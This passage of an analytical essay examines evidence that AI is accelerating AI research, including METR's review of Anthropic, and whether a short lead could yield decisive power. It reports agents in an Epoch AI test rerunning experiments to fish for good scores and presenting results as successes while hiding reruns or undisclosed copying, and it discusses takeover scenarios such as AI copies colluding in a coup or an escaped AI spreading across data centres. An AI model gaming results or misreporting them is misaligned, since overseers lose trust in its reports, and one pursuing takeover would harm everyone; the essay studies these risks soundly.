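In the first case, the doublings would all fit into two years if nothing stopped them, though eventually something would. In the second, researchers have to wait for experiments, and that change alone stops the acceleration. In the third, they still have to wait, but good ideas run out more slowly, so the loop accelerates again. This resembles Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on whether *k* is above or below 1. Nobody has measured *f* or *s* well enough to know which case applies to AI. A doubling in the pace of progress wouldn't settle the question, because the pace could double once as companies adopt a useful tool and then stay at the new level.

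### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the data covered unreleased models, but that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try them.

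Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The public evidence is mainly the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores since October 2025 rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the method, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the index alone can't rule out a speed-up of only 10%.

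The figure also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, so that a return to normal would look like acceleration. Whether rivals are speeding up too matters for decisive advantage, because a speed-up at only one company would lengthen its lead. In its October safety report, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research.

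METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not share a view. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

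If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI assistance alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the equal shares and exponents from the worked example, that speedup requires roughly a sixfold gain in labour. If the total acceleration is 1.4-fold instead, it requires less than a threefold gain.

Other estimates of the gain in labour vary widely. In informal Slack polls in October, conducted by emoji reaction, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treats this result as very loose evidence. Cotra finds it surprisingly close to her own tenfold estimate. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic only about 1.6 times as fast.

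A fourfold productivity figure that Anthropic had published with Mythos Preview was already disputed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing them in exchange for staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers this very unlikely. Workers may well judge their speed by the tasks on which AI helps most, and they can't easily notice the experiments they didn't need to run. A sixfold gain by October would still be a remarkable change from a 1.6-fold gain early in the year, even allowing for better models and more practice.

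Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures from training, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this material because it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the two most important points: how firmly the evidence supports a doubling and how much of the doubling comes from AI. METR adds that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

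Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Many forecasters have since revised their dates (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There’s No Time*).

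### A single step or a steeper slope?

Anthropic's released models fit a simpler explanation, that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and progress then returned to its old rate. The score of Claude Mythos 5 suggested such a return. Mowshowitz was sceptical of this explanation but accepted that it was consistent with the public models.

The nine weeks between those two models are too short to distinguish a one-time jump from a sustained faster rate. Over six months, AECI scores would rise 6.8 points at the old rate of 13.6 points a year and 12.9 points at 1.9 times that rate, a difference large enough to see. METR had scores for newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, which extended the record. It could place each one on the same timeline as the released models by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to it.

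According to Brinsa, the newer models made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz reports that including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, the figure in one of Anthropic's system cards, to 1.9 times. The jump accounts for part of that, since a 5.8-point jump in a year that otherwise kept to the old rate would make the year look 1.4 times as fast. On this rough calculation, reaching 1.9 would take another 6 points from other gains. A jump followed by faster progress fits best, though most of the evidence for the faster progress comes from models that outsiders can't test.

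### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than from more compute.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate, centered just below twofold, and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe,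 but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic had warned in the filing for its stock-market listing that it might very soon meet the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

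The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and it doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate of a doubling. The baselines also differ. METR compares recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had a slow period before late 2025, its progress could be twice METR's baseline without being twice the policy's. The announcement is still notable because Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares, told investors that it had reached its own safety threshold, three months after telling the public that it hadn't.

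### Can AI do a whole research project?

Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one people had recently found (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The agents had to improve on a strong existing method for training a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

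On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for this and excluded improvements that broke the rules. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't help at all.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote up their results as successes, but they had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its working that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. A company that relied on agents like these would need people to check every result, which would use up some of the time it hoped to save.

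Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did better but still fell short of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra based its method on a partial reconstruction of SDPO without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Since these models already had a good answer to draw on, a lack of ideas can't fully explain their difficulty.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reached a similar result with a different method. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, attributes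 such failures to a lack of creativity and judgement. It adds that even if agents overcome these limits, others may slow progress, such as a shortage of compute or the need to collect data from real-world experiments. Some bottlenecks may not be visible yet because progress has not been fast enough to reach them.

These tests are good evidence against full automation, but METR doesn't claim full automation. It reports that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers told it of "signs of life". An agent that did all the engineering but none of the thinking would fail both tests and still save a researcher a lot of time. Epoch AI's standard is also demanding, because SDPO worked well enough to publish and many human attempts to improve training don't.

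Hidden bottlenecks are harder to rule out. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details, and a search for obvious bottlenecks would miss the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in their newsletter.

### Getting more from each experiment

If compute for experiments is the bottleneck, choosing better experiments partly relieves it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models do this on eight AI research tasks. The model being tested decides what to try and interprets the results, while a separate agent, the same one in every run, writes the code. Each attempt has 40 hours on a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The paper compares the models with 24 human experts who worked under the same conditions, counting only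 the best attempt on each task.

The main score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and the model reaches it in 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The scores of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have since doubled about every three months, with an interval of 1.7 to 5 months.

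Faster progress in general capability doesn't fully explain the change. A doubling used to accompany a 15.7-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but now accompanies a gain of only 4.6 points. Something specific to research seems to have improved, or else the models have become skilled enough to start being useful for research.

The quality of the final results has instead improved at a steady pace, doubling every 14.6 months when measured against the expert's final score, ignoring speed. So models have become much quicker at reaching what a good expert would find in 40 hours, but how far they surpass it is still growing at the old pace. Surpassing experts may matter more for a self-sustaining loop, because a company needs improvements that its own experts wouldn't have found.

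Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having a model classify 540 of the submissions that AI researchers had chosen as their best. None contained a component that was missing from the existing literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human submissions had no new components either. About 72% of them combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing one and 8% modified one. The tasks evidently reward skilful combination of known methods, so they can't show whether AI lacks an inventiveness that people have.

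The tasks are also tidier than real research, because the problem is already chosen and there is a quick, reliable way to score progress. On versions of four tasks without such scoring, two models' multipliers fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest humans began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point.

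A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, which would save compute. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model had closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the smallest error that random variation allows. Progress has been steady, and if the trend continues, models would not close 90% of the gap until 2030.

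Some forecasters expect a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software fast enough to sustain rapid progress on a fixed supply of chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent trend into one forecasting model, the probability that better choice of experiments alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI's skill at work on one chip, with quick feedback, grows at the same rate as its skill at running experiments across a large data centre.

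### Progress beyond checkable work

Ramez Naam's objection to METR's task-length chart also applies to METR's assessment of Anthropic. He found that agents could reliably handle everyday work only in short pieces. If research consists mostly of such work, benchmark scores might rise steeply while what a laboratory can do changes little.

The best reply to Naam's doubt is that METR measured what the research produced as well as what the agents could do unaided. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, that estimate holds however often a person had to step in. But METR measured this improvement on well-specified tasks, so Naam's doubt also applies to the results. Anthropic's progress could be accelerating only on tests with clear answers.

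The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that this would be enough. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he argues that AI research has unusually good checkable measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods that improve such measures also tend to be general. For example, developers first worked out reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, then found them useful in many other fields. Patel also reports a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it better and generating it artificially. AI researchers can do both without expertise in medicine or law, and perhaps AI can too.

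One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, replies that it is hard to define a measure that models can't game. Epoch AI's agents, for example, reran experiments until chance gave them a good score. Reasoning models partly support Patel, but the clearest speed-up after 2024 was in mathematics and programming, and the best models of late 2026 still fell short of an employee's standard on Epoch AI's office tasks. A feedback loop could therefore exist but mainly improve skills whose results can be checked. Those skills include finding flaws in software and improving the next model, so the loop could greatly affect who holds power even if it never made models better at ordinary office work.

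## Could a short lead become decisive without any jump?

A short lead could become decisive without a jump, but a lead of a few months, like those between developers so far, probably wouldn't be enough by itself. AI progress would have to speed up further progress, so that each month of lead meant a larger gap in capability. The leader would then have to turn better software into power before its rivals caught up, or stop them from catching up. All of this could happen without a break in the trend. Turning software into power is the hardest part, because a leader can't build factories or disarm a nuclear rival as fast as it can improve software.

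### Kokotajlo's argument

In 2019 Kokotajlo assumed, as gradualists do, that AI would advance gradually. He supposed that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a description he had heard from Christiano. But he disagreed with the gradualists' conclusion, arguing that there was still at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

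He starts from military history and borrows Elo ratings from chess, where a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Fighter planes facing planes 30 years older would be limited only by how much ammunition they could carry. He concludes that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years.

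The historical evidence is less clear than this suggests. A German army sent back to 1910 would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts, and the United States failed in Afghanistan against fighters with much older weapons. The 30-year figure also comes from large countries, and a company that spends $1 billion a year, about a hundred-thousandth of world output, would presumably need a longer lead.

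In Kokotajlo's account, the leading project pulls ahead by keeping its own ideas secret while using those that others publish. The project with the most secret ideas has the most ideas to work with, so it doesn't have to invent more than all the others combined.

One objection is that a company that refuses to sell its inventions gives up income, which its competitors can spend on research. Kokotajlo replied that DeepMind had operated for years without a profit, on its parent company's money. That may not work in a boom, because a backer who can afford a leading laboratory one year might be relatively poor two years later. But a company can sell access to a model without revealing how it built it, much as search engines keep their algorithms secret.

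The other main objection is that secrets leak. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thinks a single company could do better because it has to keep its secrets for only a few years. He also argues that human spies won't work 100 times faster just because AI research does.

In his example, the leading companies stop publishing and one of them is a year ahead. Leaks cut its lead to six months, but by then six months brings as much progress as 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, so the example also depends on progress speeding up by about another factor of three.

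### The mistake about clock time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew a central part of his argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 30 ideas that a follower lacks, and the follower discovers 10 a year, the lead is three years. If everyone starts working ten times faster, the follower would discover those 30 ideas in less than four months, and the leader would need 300 to stay three years ahead.

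Kokotajlo compares two projects that hoard all their ideas to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from published work, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks a lot. He concluded that for a project that contributes only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

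He still thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive advantage and that such leads are fairly common in technology, but he has given up his reason for expecting the leader to keep one. He adds that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research when the takeoff began would probably still get a decisive advantage. Rivals have usually matched the best public model within two to four months, which is at or below the bottom of his range.

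### A three-month lead under two kinds of growth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them three months behind. If capability keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the leader stays about 1.8 times ahead (2<sup>3/3.6</sup>). If the doubling time halved once to 1.8 months and then held steady, the lead would rise to about 3.2 times and stay there.

Now suppose that better AI keeps speeding up AI research. A simple formula for this is

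d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>2</sup>

where *A* is capability and *k* sets the strength of the feedback. When capability doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too. The solution is *A* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*)), which becomes infinite at a date *T*. The follower reaches every level three months after the leader, so its own date is three months after *T*. The leader's advantage is therefore

1 + 3/(months left until *T*)

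| Time before the leader's date | Leader's advantage | Time until the leader's capability doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.25 | 6 months |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 3 months |
| 3 months | 2 | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 4 | 2 weeks |
| 1 week | 14 | 3.5 days |

The follower is three months behind in every row, and neither developer's curve jumps. The leader's advantage stays below the 1.8 of the exponential case until about four months before the leader's date.

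Capability can't grow to infinity, so suppose it hits a ceiling at the level the leader reaches one month before its growth curve would become infinite. The leader is then four times as capable as the follower, but it has stopped improving. Its advantage falls to three times after one month and two times after two, and disappears after three. A higher ceiling would make the peak advantage larger, but the follower would still catch up three months after the leader reached the ceiling. The leader has only those three months to use its advantage, unless it can slow the follower down.

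The model also assumes that both developers have the same *k*, which is unlikely if one has more chips. A year before the leader's date, a follower whose *k* was 25% higher would be on course to arrive on the same day as the leader. Copying could also shorten the lag. If it cut the lag to one month, the leader's advantage a month before its date would be 2 instead of 4. If the leader sold access to its best AI model, rivals could use it in their own research, which would remove much of the leader's advantage.

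Nobody knows whether AI progress will follow a formula like this. The doubling in pace that METR estimated at Anthropic is consistent with it but doesn't settle the question.

### Feedback through the economy

Even if AI doesn't speed up its own research, an early lead could grow through the economy. Tobias Sytsma's full RAND study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models a leading and a following bloc of countries. A decisive economic advantage exists when the leader's gains keep widening the gap and the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter.

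The model has two feedback loops that work without self-improving AI. In one, using AI widely produces experience that improves it, and better AI gets used more widely. In the other, the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it use more AI and earn still more. When chips are plentiful, the first loop comes down to two equations:

d*x*/d*t* = λ<sub>*x*</sub>*x* + β*z*

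d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* + λ<sub>*z*</sub>*z*

Here *x* is the gap in the quality of AI and *z* is the gap in how widely each economy uses it, both on a logarithmic scale. A negative λ means a gap would shrink on its own, because the follower copies the leader. But each gap also widens the other, at rates set by β and ρ, and if βρ is greater than λ<sub>*x*</sub>λ<sub>*z*</sub>, both gaps grow anyway. In one of Sytsma's examples, both λs are −0.2 and both β and ρ are 0.9. If the leader starts 10% ahead on both, its advantage is about 21% after one year, 47% after two, and more than twentyfold after five, provided chips never run short.

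Sytsma ran the model with thousands of random combinations of values. The table shows the results for the shortest and longest head starts, broken down by how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens more slowly | Income gap reaches 100-fold within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
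| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start widens the gap but hardly affects whether it closes. However, a head start in this model is a period in which the leader gets an outside boost, which then fades, rather than the time a follower needs to catch up. Even the largest boost would put the leader only about 28% ahead in each area after three months.

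The percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ<sub>*x*</sub>, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew values evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which means that in more than 60% of the runs better AI directly widened the leader's technological gap. When that happens, the gap keeps growing under nearly any of the other assumptions, and these runs produced 96% of the 100-fold outcomes. Someone who thought λ<sub>*x*</sub> was probably negative would get very different results from the same model.

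The process is also slow. According to the short summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI and 14.5 years without it, though some runs took only three years. The follower would have time to respond, for instance by restricting the leader's supply of chips. Strong measures of this kind, taken once the leader's income was five times the follower's, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing AI but only 12% of cases with it. The study assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and stays under control, and it does not examine whether the richer bloc could give the poorer one orders.

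### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that wealth alone might eventually give a country a decisive advantage. He applies the formula from the toy model to whole economies. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on building more of them, which raises output further, so larger economies grow faster. If two countries didn't trade or copy each other, the larger one would end up with nearly all of their combined output.

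Trade changes this, because countries that trade grow as one large economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, and Davidson thinks leading in AI could take the United States past half on its own. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 73%.

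No country can make everything it needs. The machines that print advanced chips come from one Dutch company, ASML, which took many years to develop them. Davidson answers that a leader could accept the losses from going without trade. If every country's output fell by two-thirds, a country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still do so, and its output could soon recover.

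Davidson finds the objection about copying the most convincing. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might show a German factory how to build better robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks the most likely version of this is a group of allies extending today's restrictions on chip exports.

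Kokotajlo disagreed in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that people who take apart an imported robot work at human speed, so the design would be obsolete by the time they understood it. Davidson replied that they would have AI to help them. Whether that help is enough depends largely on how good the AI is. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write, progress at its fastest is so rapid that Davidson equates a six-month lead to having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times faster and are much smarter. Davidson accepted that followers might be too slow in that case.

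Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about how fast industry could grow. Davidson expects AI software to stop improving rapidly at some point, after which followers would soon have AI that was about as good. A leader six months ahead would need more than half of the world's useful machinery by then. Kokotajlo thinks industry might grow fast enough for that, but Davidson is less sure.

A leader might also make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

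### From better software to power

A short lead gives a country little time to build anything physical, so its quickest route to power is probably through computers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an AI cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. It would need no factory, and the attacker could copy it at almost no cost. Power grids and water systems are easy targets because they often run old software that operators can't update without shutting something down. A flaw found during a three-month lead might therefore still be usable years later.

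Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result of such an attack "subnuclear dominance", because the victim would still have its nuclear weapons. They distinguish this from a "strategic monopoly", in which the leader can also prevent nuclear retaliation and so has complete control. Only a strategic monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's definition. A country that had lost its power grid might also decide to use its nuclear weapons.

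Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made a similar objection to Davidson's essay. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country, because both can threaten it with nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that his essay had overlooked this, but replied that a country with such a large economic lead would at some point have the technology to stop its rivals from retaliating.

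*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another. But the lead would have to last long enough to develop sensors and interceptors and build them in large numbers. A few months seems much too short for that unless AI can also speed up manufacturing enormously. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the real attack, and a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

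Trying to remove a rival's nuclear deterrent could be dangerous even if the attempt failed. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear powers that doubt they could retaliate after an attack are more likely to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. A leader that seemed close to removing a rival's deterrent might therefore push the rival to automate its response. Few people understand both sides of the problem. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI experts are not experts on nuclear deterrence, and nuclear experts don't necessarily follow the latest advances in AI.

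### Sabotage and pre-emption

Rivals could act before the leader finishes. Hendrycks and colleagues think that any country making a bid for a monopoly on advanced AI would face sabotage, from covert interference with training runs to missile strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. There are precedents for wanting to strike first. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

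*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites actual sabotage, including the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied operations against Nazi Germany's. It adds that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it.

A short lead in smooth growth makes both conditions harder to meet. In the toy model, the leader is only 25% ahead a year before its date, which seems too small a lead to justify bombing a data centre. By the time it is four times as capable as its rival, it may be much better at defending its computers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if covert sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missile attack would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making data centres more transparent, building them far from cities, and agreeing in advance on how each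 side would escalate.

The leader can also sabotage its rivals. In his exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo argued that a leader who expected a rival to catch up in six months would look for ways to delay that rival, and that a superintelligent AI would probably find some. Davidson thought this was probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument. If the leader could keep rivals from building comparable AI for years, it would have time to build the factories and weapons that it couldn't build in a few months.

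### A company

Outgrowing everyone else would be the hardest way for a company to become dominant. Davidson estimates that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as machines and buildings. A company that started with $1 trillion would need to double its capital every month to pass that total in nine months. With a three-month lead, it would need to double its capital every ten or eleven days. Davidson estimates that capital would double once a year just after AI matches people at all kinds of work. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.19 trillion in three months. He later decided that the relevant AI would be more advanced and growth therefore faster, but he still thinks the company probably wouldn't overtake the rest of the world.

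The leading company would also be subject to a government with an army, courts and strong reasons to intervene. Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo answered that the company might not have to fight its government if it could take it over from within, through lobbying and "maybe some skullduggery". For example, it might persuade the government to merge all the country's AI projects in order to beat China, with the company's managers in charge and its models running on all the projects' chips. That would remove its domestic rivals without any further technical progress. Such a takeover would require political skill rather than factories, and a few months might be enough time to do it.

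### A state

A state already has an army and factories, and it can order its companies to share their discoveries. So the lead that matters is its lead over other countries, which has been longer. Chinese developers have mostly taken six to nine months to pass an American record. In the toy model, a six-month lag gives the leader a sevenfold rather than fourfold advantage one month before its date.

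But a government doesn't automatically benefit from that lead. It would need access to its companies' best models and would have to stop them from selling the same abilities abroad. Its main rivals have nuclear weapons and intelligence services. A state still has a better chance than a company of turning a lead into power, but it also gives its rivals more reason to strike first.

### An AI acting for itself

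If an AI pursues its own goals, the gaps between developers may matter very little. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo described a world in which up to five companies each run a million copies of one to three leading models. The AIs doing nearly all the work would then act on about ten sets of values.

Copies of one system could also work inside several developers at once. Suppose three rival companies use the same model to write code and run experiments. None has a lead, and if one tried to take over, the other two would resist. If the copies cooperate, that balance gives no protection against them. Kokotajlo also imagines different AI systems joining together in something like a coup. Rivalry between their makers might help them, because each company would be reluctant to switch its AI off first.

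Identical copies wouldn't necessarily cooperate. They would have different instructions and information, and they would need to choose the same moment to act without people noticing. Different systems would also need some reason to trust one another.

Deterrence might not work on an AI either. Nuclear retaliation deters governments because they have cities to lose, and sabotage works best against a project in a known place. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escaped AI that copies itself to scattered data centres, takes control of robots and uses them to release biological weapons. Such an AI would have no capital city to threaten, and it wouldn't need to keep people alive as workers if the robots could do their jobs. But until robots can run power stations and make chips, an AI that killed the people who do this work would eventually stop running.

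## Does smooth progress give the world warning time?

Smooth progress gives the world some warning, but at the pace of late 2026 that warning may be less than a year, and improving security at AI companies could alone take that long. Forecasters have mostly predicted the direction of AI progress correctly but got the dates wrong, usually because they expected slower progress. Even a forecaster who got the trend right wouldn't have known what AI could do at each point along it. In 2026, for example, AI solved two of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and almost nobody had predicted this from its rising test scores.

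### How many months are left?

Warning time runs from the first clear evidence that a dangerous capability is coming until it arrives. People need part of that time to notice the evidence and part of it to act. If capability has to double *n* more times and each doubling takes *d* months, the time to spare is

*W* = *n* × *d* − (months to notice + months to act)

Suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. In May 2026, the longest horizon METR could measure reliably was 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log<sub>2</sub>(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings. That would take about 24 months at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, 12 months at the recent pace of one every 3.6 months, and 6 months if the pace doubled again.

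The table allows three months for noticing, roughly how long METR took to study Anthropic and publish its findings, and then 6 or 12 months for acting. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks AI companies might need that long to fix their security.

| Doubling time | Months until a one-month horizon | To spare if acting takes 6 months | To spare if acting takes 12 months |
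|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| 3.6 months | 12 | 3 | −3 |
| 1.8 months | 6 | −3 | −9 |

A negative number means that the capability arrives before the better security does. At the old pace, even the slow response finishes nine months early, but at the recent pace only the quick one finishes in time.

The one-month threshold is only an example, because nobody knows which time horizon would be dangerous. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that automation might start to speed up AI research substantially at about that length, although he meant tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Cotra gives a reason the threshold could be lower. Most month-long software projects break into shorter pieces, so agents that consistently managed 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size going, with some planning the work and others doing it. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because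 dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

By November 2026 the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week. At the recent pace, they would reach tasks that take a working month after about two more doublings, or a little over seven months. If METR's horizons were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the error ErnestScribbler considered, the models would get there more than four months earlier or later.

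Naam's figures would change it much more. He finds a 33-fold gap between METR-based estimates and everyday work at OpenAI, which would take five doublings to close, or 18 months at METR's pace. METR's figures are probably the better guide to the risk from hacking, where a program can often check whether an attack worked. Naam's are more relevant to whether AI can run a whole research programme.

The formula also depends on the doubling time staying constant. If each doubling took 80% as long as the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the 12 months would shrink to nine and a half without any jump. Mowshowitz warns that small changes in acceleration can greatly change when things happen. He also distinguishes a visible takeover from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A response has to take effect before that point, which could come while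 people still seem to be in charge.

### What would people notice?

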